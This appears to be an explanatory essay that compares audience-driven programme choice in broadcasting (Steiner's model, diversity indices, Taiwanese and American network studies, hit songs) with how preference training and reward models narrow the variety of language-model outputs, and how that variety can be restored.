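Here d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, c is the effect of length on the choice, and qA and qB are the strengths of the two models with the effect of length removed. A statistical program estimates c, qA and qB together from the votes. It can separate length from strength because the lengths vary from one prompt to the next. Sometimes the wordier model writes the shorter answer, and the votes in those cases show how well it does without its usual advantage.

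Suppose model A wins 65 percent of its comparisons with model B, which corresponds to a total gap of about 0.62 in the formula. If A's answers are typically longer and the fit attributes 0.40 of that gap to length, the remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of about 55 percent for answers of equal length. Style control works the same way, with further terms for headings, list items and bold type.

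Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for answer length in an automatic test in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers against those of a fixed reference model. Before the correction, the reference model won only 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3 percent when asked to be verbose. After the correction, it won 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The correction also raised the correlation between the test's rankings and those from human votes on the website Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

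In August 2024, Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, introduced style control, which adjusts its rankings for the effect of length and formatting on human votes. Length influenced votes far more than headings, lists or bold type did. After the adjustment, two small models with a chatty style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Length control, like loudness normalization, stops a known cue from counting towards the result. Normalization is more precise, because turning a song down changes only its volume. The regression doesn't distinguish padding from a useful extra paragraph. If longer answers win partly because they are more complete, the length coefficient c includes some of the effect of completeness, and the correction removes some of the advantage that models gained from giving more complete answers. The regression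 also assumes that length has the same effect for every kind of question, although people may want two pages on a contract and one line on a train time.

Both corrections also adjust the comparison without changing the work being compared. Producers went on making loud masters after streaming services adopted loudness normalization, and a length-controlled leaderboard doesn't alter a reward model that favours long answers. To change what the language model writes, its developer also has to correct the reward used in training.

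Removing one cue leaves the others in place. Shepherd has heard pairs of masters that measure the same in LUFS, yet one still seems louder. He attributes this to the balance of bass and treble and to contrasts within the song, which a producer can also adjust. Controlling for length, headings and bold type does nothing about vagueness or jargon, where *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found the largest disagreements between models and people. Those researchers had to choose five features before they could test them. Searching inside a reward model can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, such as the penalty for web addresses, but even in that small model the features found this way explained only part of the differences in reward.

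## How competing for the largest audience affects variety

Callout surveys, preview cards and reward models all score one work at a time. A broadcaster that wants the largest audience also has to consider what its rivals are showing, because a comedy draws fewer viewers when three other channels already offer one. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether this competition makes channels more alike or more varied.

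### Steiner's model

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner described a radio market in which competing stations copy one another. In his model, stations earn money only from advertising, so each wants as many listeners as possible. Every listener likes one type of programme, enjoys all programmes of that type equally, and switches off when no station offers it. Stations that offer the same type split its audience evenly.

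The model works the same way for television. Suppose that of 100 viewers, 70 watch only comedy, 20 only drama and 10 only documentaries, and that channels join the market one at a time. Each newcomer could attract these numbers of viewers:

| New channel | With comedy | With drama | With a documentary | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 20 | 10 | Comedy |
| Second | 35 | 20 | 10 | Comedy |
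| Third | 23.3 | 20 | 10 | Comedy |
| Fourth | 17.5 | 20 | 10 | Drama |
| Fifth | 17.5 | 10 | 10 | Comedy |
| Sixth | 14 | 10 | 10 | Comedy |
| Seventh | 11.7 | 10 | 10 | Comedy |
| Eighth | 10 | 10 | 10 | Any |

If there are only three channels, they all show comedy and 30 people have nothing to watch. Documentaries aren't worth showing until there are eight channels, and even then another comedy would draw just as many viewers.

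One company that owned all three channels would instead show one programme of each type and reach all 100 people, because a second comedy would only take viewers from its first. Steiner concluded that a monopoly might serve listeners better than competition. Another way to increase variety was to add channels. A writer in The New York Review of Books expected that if television had as many stations as radio, with 36 of them showing soap operas, at least one would try ballet.

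Steiner assumed that every programme carries a fixed amount of advertising. Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Public Goods*, let channels choose how much to carry. If viewers saw no difference between two comedies, each channel would keep cutting its adverts to win the other's audience until neither earned anything, so one of them would do better to show drama. Real channels can profitably offer the same type because programmes within a type differ, as when one country station plays classics and another plays current hits. The second country station is therefore worth something to listeners, which makes it harder to call wasteful.

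Anderson and Coate still found some wasteful duplication. In their model of two competing channels, when adverts hardly bother viewers, both channels choose the more popular type of programme if its audience is more than twice the size of the other's. Society would do better with one channel of each type unless the popular type's audience is more than about three times as large. Competition therefore gives the wrong result when the ratio is between two and about three, a much narrower range than in Steiner's model. In the model from *Is Having More Channels Really Better?*, rival broadcasters choose moderately different types of programme, but adding competitors can lower programme quality.

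### When viewers accept a second choice

In Steiner's model, viewers switch off if their favourite type of programme isn't on. *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (Beebe, 1977) gave counterexamples to his result, and the best-known change lets viewers accept a second choice. If the example also includes a quiz show that is nobody's favourite but that all 100 people would watch if their favourite type were not on, the owner of three channels can reach everyone by showing the quiz on one of them. Adding a comedy would cost money and only move 70 people from one of the owner's channels to another, so the owner offers only the quiz, however strongly people would prefer something else.

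Three competing channels would serve viewers better in this case. Two would show comedy, with 35 viewers each, and the third would show the quiz to the remaining 30. No channel could gain by changing its programme. Seventy people would get their favourite type, whereas nobody would under the single owner.

According to the "least objectionable program" theory of Paul Klein, a former head of audience measurement at NBC, people first decide to watch television and then look for whatever they mind least. They complain about the programmes but leave the set on. *Policy Discourse and Broadcast Practice* explains that people's first choices vary a great deal but their second choices are much more alike, so a network can attract a larger audience by aiming for the second choices. Music stations reason similarly when they avoid songs that many listeners dislike.

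### Counting viewers and weighing how much they care

A rating counts the quiz show's reluctant viewers the same way it would count 100 devoted ones. Advertisers mostly pay for the number of people who see their adverts, so a channel has little reason to care how much viewers enjoy a programme as long as they keep watching. Michael Spence and Bruce Owen analysed the effects of this incentive in 1977. Wildman and Owen (1984) explain in *Program Competition and Diversity in the New Video Industry* that competition for advertising is biased against programmes that are expensive, that have small audiences, or that a few people value very highly.

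Suppose advertisers pay $1 per viewer. In the original example, the third channel would then earn about $23 from a comedy and $10 from a documentary. But with two comedies already available, comedy viewers might value a third at only 50 cents each, or about $12 in all, while documentary fans might be willing to pay $5 each, or $50 in all. A channel paid by advertisers would therefore choose the comedy, while one that could charge each viewer the full value of the programme would choose the documentary.

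Advertisers don't value all viewers equally. *Television Station Ownership Structure and the Quantity and Quality of TV Programming* (Crawford, 2007) cites research by Wilbur which found that the supply of programmes matched advertisers' preferences, such as a preference for reaching men, more closely than it matched viewers' preferences.

Subscriptions only partly let people show how much they care, because a channel usually has to charge everyone the same price. Suppose two of the ten documentary fans would pay $12 each and the other eight $2 each, so the programme is worth $40 to all ten together. At a price of $12 the channel collects $24, and at $2 it collects $20. If the documentary costs $30, nobody makes it. If it costs $22, the channel makes it but shuts out eight people it could have served at no extra cost.

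Selling several channels together can solve part of this problem. Wildman and Owen give an example in which one viewer would pay $10 for programme A and $3 for programme B, while another would pay $6 for A and $9 for B. Sold separately, A earns at most $12 and B at most $9. Sold as a pair for $13, they earn $26. If A costs $14 to make and B costs $6, A is profitable to make only if it is sold with B.

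In Anderson and Coate's model, viewers are offered at least as many types of programme when channels can charge them as when they can't, and sometimes more. But broadcasters may set prices that capture nearly all the benefit, and Wildman and Owen point out that viewers who still prefer the free channels can be worse off. When enough viewers leave for pay television, a free programme may lose part of its budget or disappear. By 1984, some major boxing matches that free television would once have shown were available only for a fee.

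AI companies lose similar information when they discard how strongly a rater preferred one answer to another. A reward model trained on all raters' choices together can also fail to reflect what a minority of them want.

### How researchers measure variety

To test these theories, researchers sort programmes into types and calculate how evenly the schedule is spread over them. The usual tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists developed to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry. It is the sum of the squared shares:

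H = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

If a schedule is 70 percent comedy, 20 percent drama and 10 percent documentaries, H is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54. A higher H means less variety. McDonald and Lin (2004), in *The Effect of New Networks on U.S. Television Diversity*, prefer Simpson's D, which is 1 − H, the probability that two programmes picked at random belong to different types. In this example, D is 0.46.

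Both measures depend heavily on the list of types. If a researcher divides the comedies equally into sitcoms and sketch shows, D rises from 0.46 to about 0.71, although the schedule hasn't changed. If the researcher combines comedy and drama as fiction, D falls to 0.18. McDonald and Lin recommend dividing D by the highest value possible with k types, which is 1 − 1/k. That helps, but the three results still differ widely, at 0.69, 0.94 and 0.36. It is therefore safer to compare years within a study than levels between studies.

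An index for the whole schedule also doesn't measure how varied the programs are at any one time. If three networks each add a documentary at nine on Tuesday, the schedule as a whole becomes more varied, but someone watching at nine has less choice. Researchers therefore also count how many types of program the networks offer in each half-hour. For three networks, the average ranges from 1, if they always show the same type, to 3, if all three always show different types.

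### Taiwan's three networks

For more than twenty years three networks dominated television in Taiwan. The satellite service Star TV began a Chinese-language channel in 1991, cable became legal in 1993, and the three networks lost viewers. In *Market Competition and Programming Diversity*, Li and Chiang (2001) sorted 44,472 of the networks' programmes into 19 types to see how the networks responded. They used a separate list of 12 story types for the hour from eight to nine, when all three networks showed Mandarin-language drama series.

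| Year | H, whole day | H, prime time | H, eight to nine | Types per half-hour in prime time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.097 | 0.157 | 0.175 | 2.13 |
| 1991 | 0.095 | 0.164 | 0.182 | 2.12 |
| 1993 | 0.092 | 0.157 | 0.214 | 1.97 |
| 1996 | 0.104 | 0.187 | 0.315 | 1.82 |

Over the whole day, variety rose slightly until 1993 and then fell slightly. The chance that two programmes picked at random were of different types went from 90.3 to 89.6 percent over the full ten years. These whole-day figures don't support Li and Chiang's conclusion that variety fell year by year as competition grew.

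H changed more in prime time, rising from 0.157 to 0.187. News reports grew from 12 to almost 25 percent of prime-time programmes, but that would have raised H only to about 0.166 if all the other types had shrunk in proportion. Most of the rise came from greater concentration among the other programmes, where the share of Mandarin series and variety shows grew from 54 percent in 1986 to 62 percent in 1996.

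Variety fell most in the hour from eight to nine, which had the most viewers and the most expensive adverts. Rural stories grew from 6 percent of the series in that hour in 1986 to 49 percent in 1996. Li and Chiang suggest that the networks returned to types of series that had already succeeded because experiments were expensive and risky. However, they counted only the three networks, and they acknowledge that viewers with cable may have had far more variety in total.

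### American networks

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to increase variety by regulating ownership. Its financial interest and syndication rules, introduced around 1970 and repealed by 1995, limited the networks' financial stake in the programmes they broadcast. Einstein's study for the FCC, *Program Diversity and the Program Selection Process on Broadcast Network Television* (2002), used 22 programme types to measure variety in prime-time schedules from 1966 to 1974 and from 1989 to 2002.

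Variety on the three old networks rose and fell without any lasting decline. It was high in the late 1960s and fell to a low in 1973, when films, crime dramas and sitcoms filled 69 percent of prime time. It reached a second low in 1997, when sitcoms and crime dramas alone filled 55 percent. By 2002 variety was back to about its 1966 level. Many program types had changed, with westerns and variety shows disappearing and reality shows arriving, so Einstein repeated the later measurements with a list of program types made for the 1990s. The scores were higher, but 1997 was still the low point.

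Einstein attributes much of the movement to costs and resale value. Networks could sell old sitcoms to local stations more easily than other programmes, which encouraged them to make more sitcoms. An hour of a news magazine cost about $400,000, compared with $2 million to $3 million for a drama. Networks also imitated successful shows. After *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* took ABC from last place to first in the ratings, ABC showed it four times a week and the other networks launched their own quiz shows. Most of these quiz shows were gone by 2002.

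The rules don't seem to have helped variety. It fell after the FCC introduced them, fell again, and then recovered once they were gone, even though the supply of programmes was becoming much more concentrated. The six largest suppliers made 48 percent of the three networks' prime-time programmes in 1989 and 82 percent in 2002.

McDonald and Lin looked at a similar period but included the newer networks Fox, UPN, WB and PAX. They used the programmes in the annual ratings lists from Nielsen, which measures American television audiences. The number of programmes on these lists rose from 81 in 1986 to 196 in 2000, and D for all networks together rose from 0.79 to 0.82. For the three old networks, D fell from 0.79 to 0.77, a difference that could easily be chance. The newer networks had a D of 0.84, so the extra variety came from them.

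The same study reports that the old networks became more specialized and less like one another. McDonald and Lin measured this by the chance that a programme from one network and a programme from the whole group were of different types, which they put at 0.57 to 0.62 in 1986 and 0.75 to 0.80 in 2000. The 1986 values can't be right, because if two programmes picked at random from the whole group differed in type 79 percent of the time, the three networks' values must average about 0.79. With that correction there was no increase, so this measure gives no evidence that the old networks specialized.

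Cable provides better evidence of specialization. In a 16-day sample of 41 American broadcast and cable networks, individual channels offered a narrower range of programming as the number of channels grew, but they also differed more from one another, so a viewer with all of them had more choice.

### Public channels and prime time in Europe

If advertising makes channels alike, channels that don't depend on it should be more varied. Farchy and Ranaivoson, in *Do public television channels provide more diversity than private ones?*, compared the largest public and private channels in Britain, France and Turkey in November 2009. BBC One, which carries no adverts, had a more varied schedule than its private rival over the whole day but a less varied one in prime time. In Turkey the public channel was more varied at all hours, and in France the private channel was.

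On all six channels, prime time was less varied than the day as a whole. Part of that is inevitable, because a few hours have room for fewer types of programme. But the public and private channels in each country also became more alike in prime time, which the shorter period can't explain. Farchy and Ranaivoson scored the difference between what the two channels showed at the same hour, with zero for programmes of the same type. In Turkey the average fell from 0.45 over the whole week to 0.15 in prime time, in France from 0.39 to 0.21, and in Britain only from 0.49 to 0.45. They suggest that any general channel that tries to maximize its audience will offer less variety, however it is funded. They call the study exploratory because it covers only six channels.

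A narrower range of programmes doesn't always change what people watch. In the Netherlands, researchers found that competition reduced the variety of programmes on offer, while the variety of what people watched stayed about the same. This can happen when channels drop programmes that few people were watching, though the loss may matter a great deal to those viewers. If documentaries take up 10 percent of the schedule but only 1 percent of viewing time, removing them noticeably changes the variety on offer but barely affects the variety of what people watch.

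### Radio formats and hit songs

American radio provided an unusually good test of Steiner's claim about single owners. A 1996 law relaxed the limits on how many stations one company could own, and a wave of mergers followed. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel found in 2001 that where ownership became more concentrated, the variety of station formats increased relative to the number of stations. Steiner would have predicted this, because a company that owns two country stations in one city competes with itself and can gain by changing one of them. However, stations with different formats may still play many of the same songs.

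Studies of the record industry disagree about whether competition goes with more variety. According to Li and Chiang's review of earlier research, Peterson and Berger found that from 1948 to 1973, strong competition went with more hits, shorter stays on the chart and more varied lyrics. A follow-up study of 1974 to 1980 supported their findings. But Burnett found that in the 1980s the industry became more concentrated than ever while popular music became substantially more varied.

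Measurements of the music itself conflict as well. In 2012 Joan Serrà and colleagues analysed about 464,000 recordings from 1955 to 2010 and found that note sequences and instrumental sounds had become less varied. In 2015 Matthias Mauch and colleagues analysed about 17,000 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010 and found no steady decline in variety. The songs became more alike in the mid-1980s and then more varied again.

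Both findings could be correct, because Serrà's team pooled the notes and sounds of each year's recordings, while Mauch's team measured how much the songs on the chart differed from one another. Songs could use simpler sequences of notes while the chart included more styles. The teams also used different collections. Serrà's early recordings are mostly ones that stayed popular, and Mauch's songs are all hits.

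In 2017, Noah Askin and Michael Mauskapf examined what audiences reward, using nearly 27,000 songs from the Hot 100. They measured how closely each song resembled other recent hits in features such as tempo and key. Songs slightly different from their competitors tended to reach higher positions than very typical or very unusual ones. A producer who only copies last year's hits is therefore making a mistake, even if chart position is all that matters. But every song in the data had already made the chart, so the study can't show how many stranger songs never got that far.

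### Separating measurement from other causes

None of these studies compares broadcasters that measured their audiences with similar ones that didn't. American networks relied on ratings both in 1968, when their schedules were varied, and in 1973, when they weren't, so ratings alone can't explain the difference. The number of rivals, the cost of each type of programme, and the ownership rules did change.

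Those conditions do seem to determine whether competition for a large audience narrows the output. Output narrowed most clearly in the most valuable hour of Taiwanese television, when three networks with falling audiences were competing for the same viewers. Variety grew where new channels could survive on smaller audiences, as in American television after 1986, and where one company owned several stations in the same city. However, several things changed at once in most of these cases. The American networks, for example, faced cable, new broadcast rivals and the end of the FCC's ownership rules within about a decade.

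Crawford had much more data, covering 1,583 American stations and 192 cable networks from 2003 to 2006, and still found few reliable links between who owned a station and the types of programme it showed. The main exception was that stations broadcast more local news when their owners also owned a local newspaper.

Farchy and Ranaivoson's comparison of prime time with the rest of the day comes closer to isolating the effect of audience size, because the owner, funding and regulator stay the same. But different people are at home in the evening, and they may want less variety than the daytime audience does.

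A cleaner test would change how the audience is measured and keep everything else the same. Something like this happened in 1991, when Billboard replaced the shop and radio station reports behind the Hot 100 with electronic counts of sales and airplay. Mauch's team date the rise of rap, the largest change in their fifty years of hits, to the same year. Some of that change may have come from the new counting method, if shops had been underreporting rap sales.

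## How preference training narrows what models write

A television network that copies its rivals has to share their audience, so it has some reason to show something different. Preference training provides no similar incentive for variety, because the reward model scores each answer separately and can give the thousandth story about a lighthouse keeper as high a score as the first. The tuned piano model lost much of its variety under the same kind of scoring.

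Sameness can mean that one model keeps giving the same answer, that different models resemble one another, or that people who write with a model's help produce more similar work. Researchers test a single model by giving it the same prompt many times, and they compare models by giving all of them the same prompt. They study people by comparing texts written with and without a model's help.

All of these tests need a measure of how similar two texts are. Usually a program turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compares the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The Vendi score converts these similarities into an effective number of different answers. For sixteen answers, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they have nothing in common.

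### Maximizing one score

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two good answers, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 1.0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means that raters would choose the first answer only 55 percent of the time. Training magnifies that slight preference. When the training objective includes a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

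starting probability × exp(reward / β)

With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the first answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second, so the model gives it 88 percent of the time. With β at 0.05, the model gives it 98 percent of the time, and with no penalty, 100 percent.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer, so that the reward for an answer falls as the answer becomes more common. Without a KL penalty, the model would then give the two answers in proportion to their rewards, or about 55 and 45 percent of the time in this example.

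### Raters' taste for familiar text

Raters may also favour whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and attribute it to well-known psychological tendencies, such as liking things more after seeing them often. They measured how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model gives its words. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the more typical answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, whichever of two base models they used.

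Some of this preference is probably reasonable, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear prose may be more predictable. But even a small bias matters when many answers are equally good, and adding raters with the same bias wouldn't help. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability, training raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β and then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If the starting model tells three equally funny jokes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time and the power is 3, the trained model tells them 78, 17 and 5 percent of the time.

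### Raters who disagree

A standard reward model is trained without information about who made each choice, so it has to give one score to an answer that some raters love and others dislike. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives each answer's average chance of being preferred over the other answers.

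Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to a request for a joke, and they would enjoy them this much on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Raters | Daring joke | Mild pun | Long anecdote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 60 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Group of 40 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average enjoyment | 6.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Average chance of winning | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The daring joke beats both the pun and the anecdote with 60 percent of the votes. The pun gets 40 percent against the daring joke but 100 percent against the anecdote, so it averages 70 percent to the daring joke's 60. Like a "least objectionable" television programme, it comes out ahead because nobody ranks it last. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes scores the pun at 1.55, the daring joke at 1.24 and the anecdote at 0. It therefore predicts that raters will choose the pun over the daring joke 58 percent of the time, although 60 percent choose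 the daring joke. If the starting model told all three equally often, training with β at 0.1 would make it tell the pun about 95 percent of the time.

The example assumes that raters always choose the reply they enjoy more, that all three pairs come up equally often, that there are plenty of votes, and that the reward model can give any reply any score. Averaging enjoyment also assumes that one person's 10 is comparable with another's. The result also depends on which replies raters compare, since the daring joke would win if the anecdote were left out.

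Pooling doesn't always favour the compromise. If the 40 raters liked the anecdote best and the daring joke least, the daring joke would have the highest Borda count and the minority would get its least favourite reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. As with television ratings, a pooled score gives too little weight to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

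*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large the loss can be. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit that a training method delivers. In the paper's model, every answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and users choose the better of two answers more reliably when the difference in worth is larger. A number that we can call sharpness determines how reliably they choose for a given difference. At a sharpness of 5, a user chooses an answer worth 0.6 over one worth 0.4 about 73 percent of the time.

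If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about half the sharpness. At a sharpness of 5 the minimum is about 2.5, so every method leaves some population with only about 40 percent of the possible benefit. Standard preference training does worse, with a distortion at least roughly equal to the sharpness when the sharpness is large, and its distortion can grow exponentially under a limit on KL divergence. Nash learning, an alternative, achieves the minimum by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. In the joke example it would choose the daring joke. These results are worst cases and don't show how much real users lose.

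Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which shows where raters disagree. In their training data, some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. This rule makes sense for dangerous requests, but for jokes it would favour inoffensive replies even more.

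### Where in training variety disappears

The first thorough measurements came from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and tested similar models that follow instructions. Each model gave 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models better at handling unfamiliar kinds of input than supervised training did, in which a model only imitates example answers. But it also made their answers to the same prompt much less varied, and by some measures even their answers to different prompts became more alike.

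Later work has shown that supervised training can do as much damage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined Olmo 3, whose developers released the model as it stood after each stage of training. One version, Think, reasons before answering, and another, Instruct, answers directly. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the embeddings were. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety:

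| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimization | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Think's supervised examples came from only two other models, which probably explains the steep first drop in variety. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had been through some preference training itself, so some of Think's narrowness may have come from R1. Instruct's supervised training started from the narrowed Think model and used examples from more sources. This training restored about 40 percent of the lost variety, but preference training then removed most of that gain.

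*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that in Liu's work, supervised training preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A habit that looks like the effect of raters' taste may therefore come from the training examples instead.

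Some of the variety that models lose in preference training consists of errors. A model that stops giving five different wrong answers to a sum, for example, becomes less varied but more useful. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 percent of the drop in variety remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. In mathematics, 57 to 64 percent of the drop remained, and on prompts with strict formatting rules, 83 percent did, so most of the narrowing in those two areas had some other cause.

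Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 different ones, while sixteen from either finished model contained about 2.6. Removing wrong answers can't explain this drop, because fiction has none. The finished models used more varied wording, but their stories were more alike in content. An AI judge still preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97 percent of the time. Versions trained only by reinforcement learning, without supervised or preference training, kept nearly all the variety but wrote no better than the base model. A finished model is therefore the better choice for writing a single story, but may not be for generating sixteen ideas.

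Lack of variety also limits what a developer gains from generating many answers. Think solved 87.7 percent of the problems on a programming test at the first attempt, and Instruct solved 81.2 percent. Given 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2 percent and Think 95.7 percent.

### Flatter summaries

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 and Mistral models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles with a clearly positive or negative tone. They then used a program to score the sentiment of each summary. They report that preference training lowered the variance of these scores by 30 to 40 percent. In a small check, three people also rated the trained models' summaries as more neutral.

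Their detailed results range more widely. The variance was 0.210 after supervised training. After reinforcement learning it fell to 0.184, 0.121 or 0.073, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. Those are drops of 12, 42 and 65 percent. Direct preference optimization reduced it by 20 to 33 percent. In reinforcement learning, the largest drop came with the strongest penalty, which is hard to explain because the penalty holds a model close to its starting point, here the most expressive version. Krasitskii and colleagues blame the penalty for suppressing emotional words, but a strong enough penalty would have to bring the variance back to 0.210. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is better evidence that summaries can become flatter than of how much they do or why.

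### How much different models resemble one another

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended requests people had made to a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, they generated 50 answers to each request. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

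Jiang and colleagues note for comparison that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that. They looked for pairs of answers to one request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all pairs in one of the original tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

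Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80 percent of the answers compared time to a river. If two people each asked a randomly chosen model, there would be about a 65 percent chance that both would get a river. Answers about time were among the least varied for the twelve subjects they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also often choose the same metaphor. Neither study has a human comparison, so how often they would is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

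### People who write with a model

Experiments with comparison groups suggest that help from AI can make people's writing and ideas more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises two of them. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. Padmakumar and He found that essays written with InstructGPT had less varied content. Karouzos and colleagues cite a third experiment, in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas.

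These results matter more than the similarity of raw outputs because the similarity persisted even though people could reject or rewrite the model's suggestions. However, the results come from older models, and comparing people who had help with people who had none can't separate the effect of preference training from other effects of sharing one assistant. Even a model with varied answers could make a group's work more alike if everyone accepted the same kind of suggestion.

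### Restoring variety

Models often contain more variety than they show. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option more than 94 percent of the time on prompts that called for an even spread of choices. Verbalized sampling uses the ability to describe a distribution. The user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke five times. *Verbalized Sampling* reports these diversity scores, averaged over several models, where 100 would mean completely unrelated answers:

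| Task | One answer at a time | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list. In the jokes test, asking for probabilities as well added less than 4 points to a gain of nearly 29, and people who rated the variety of the jokes saw almost no difference between lists with and without probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did not help on a set of simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 90 percent of the possibilities when the prompt asked for all of them, and 69 percent with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

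In a test on models at different stages of training, verbalized sampling recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Both kinds of list somewhat lowered the quality of poems, as judged by another AI model, though less so for larger models. Asking larger models to reason first, or to produce the list over several turns, raised quality instead.

Just rewording a request can also undo part of the narrowing. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or what most models would write. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35. The number of different ideas didn't rise reliably, and they didn't test whether the metaphors were good. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting and similar methods can't solve the problem alone, but they tried only one such change, stopping the model from reasoning before it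 answered.

Users have to know to ask for variety, while a change in training works by default. Krasitskii and colleagues relaxed the KL penalty on emotional words, which raised the variance of sentiment in the model's summaries from 0.121 to 0.158, about 40 percent of the way back to its level before preference training. The summaries' ROUGE score, which measures overlapping wording, fell only from 36.8 to 36.5, but this score is weak evidence of quality. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that a user or developer can steer it towards different kinds of answer, and reports that this preserved variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Neither result shows what readers would think of more varied fiction.

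Models can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that some vary more than the people they are supposed to imitate. Developers therefore need a target for variety, such as the range of answers people give, but nobody has measured that range for most creative tasks.

### A few models instead of many studios

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled what can go wrong when many people rely on the same program, a situation they called algorithmic monoculture. In their model, firms choose among job applicants using either their own judgment or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Each firm may do better by switching to the algorithm, yet the firms together may hire worse people than if they had all judged for themselves. This can happen because firms that share a ranking all overlook the same people, so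 none of them spots a good applicant whom another has missed.

Second opinions are also less useful when they come from models that make the same mistakes. Suppose human advisers are wrong on about 10 percent of questions and a chatbot on about 5 percent. If the advisers' mistakes are independent, three advisers will all be wrong on only about one question in 1,000. Three chatbots that make the same mistakes will all be wrong on about 50. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the model's help similarly benefited each writer but made the stories less varied as a collection.

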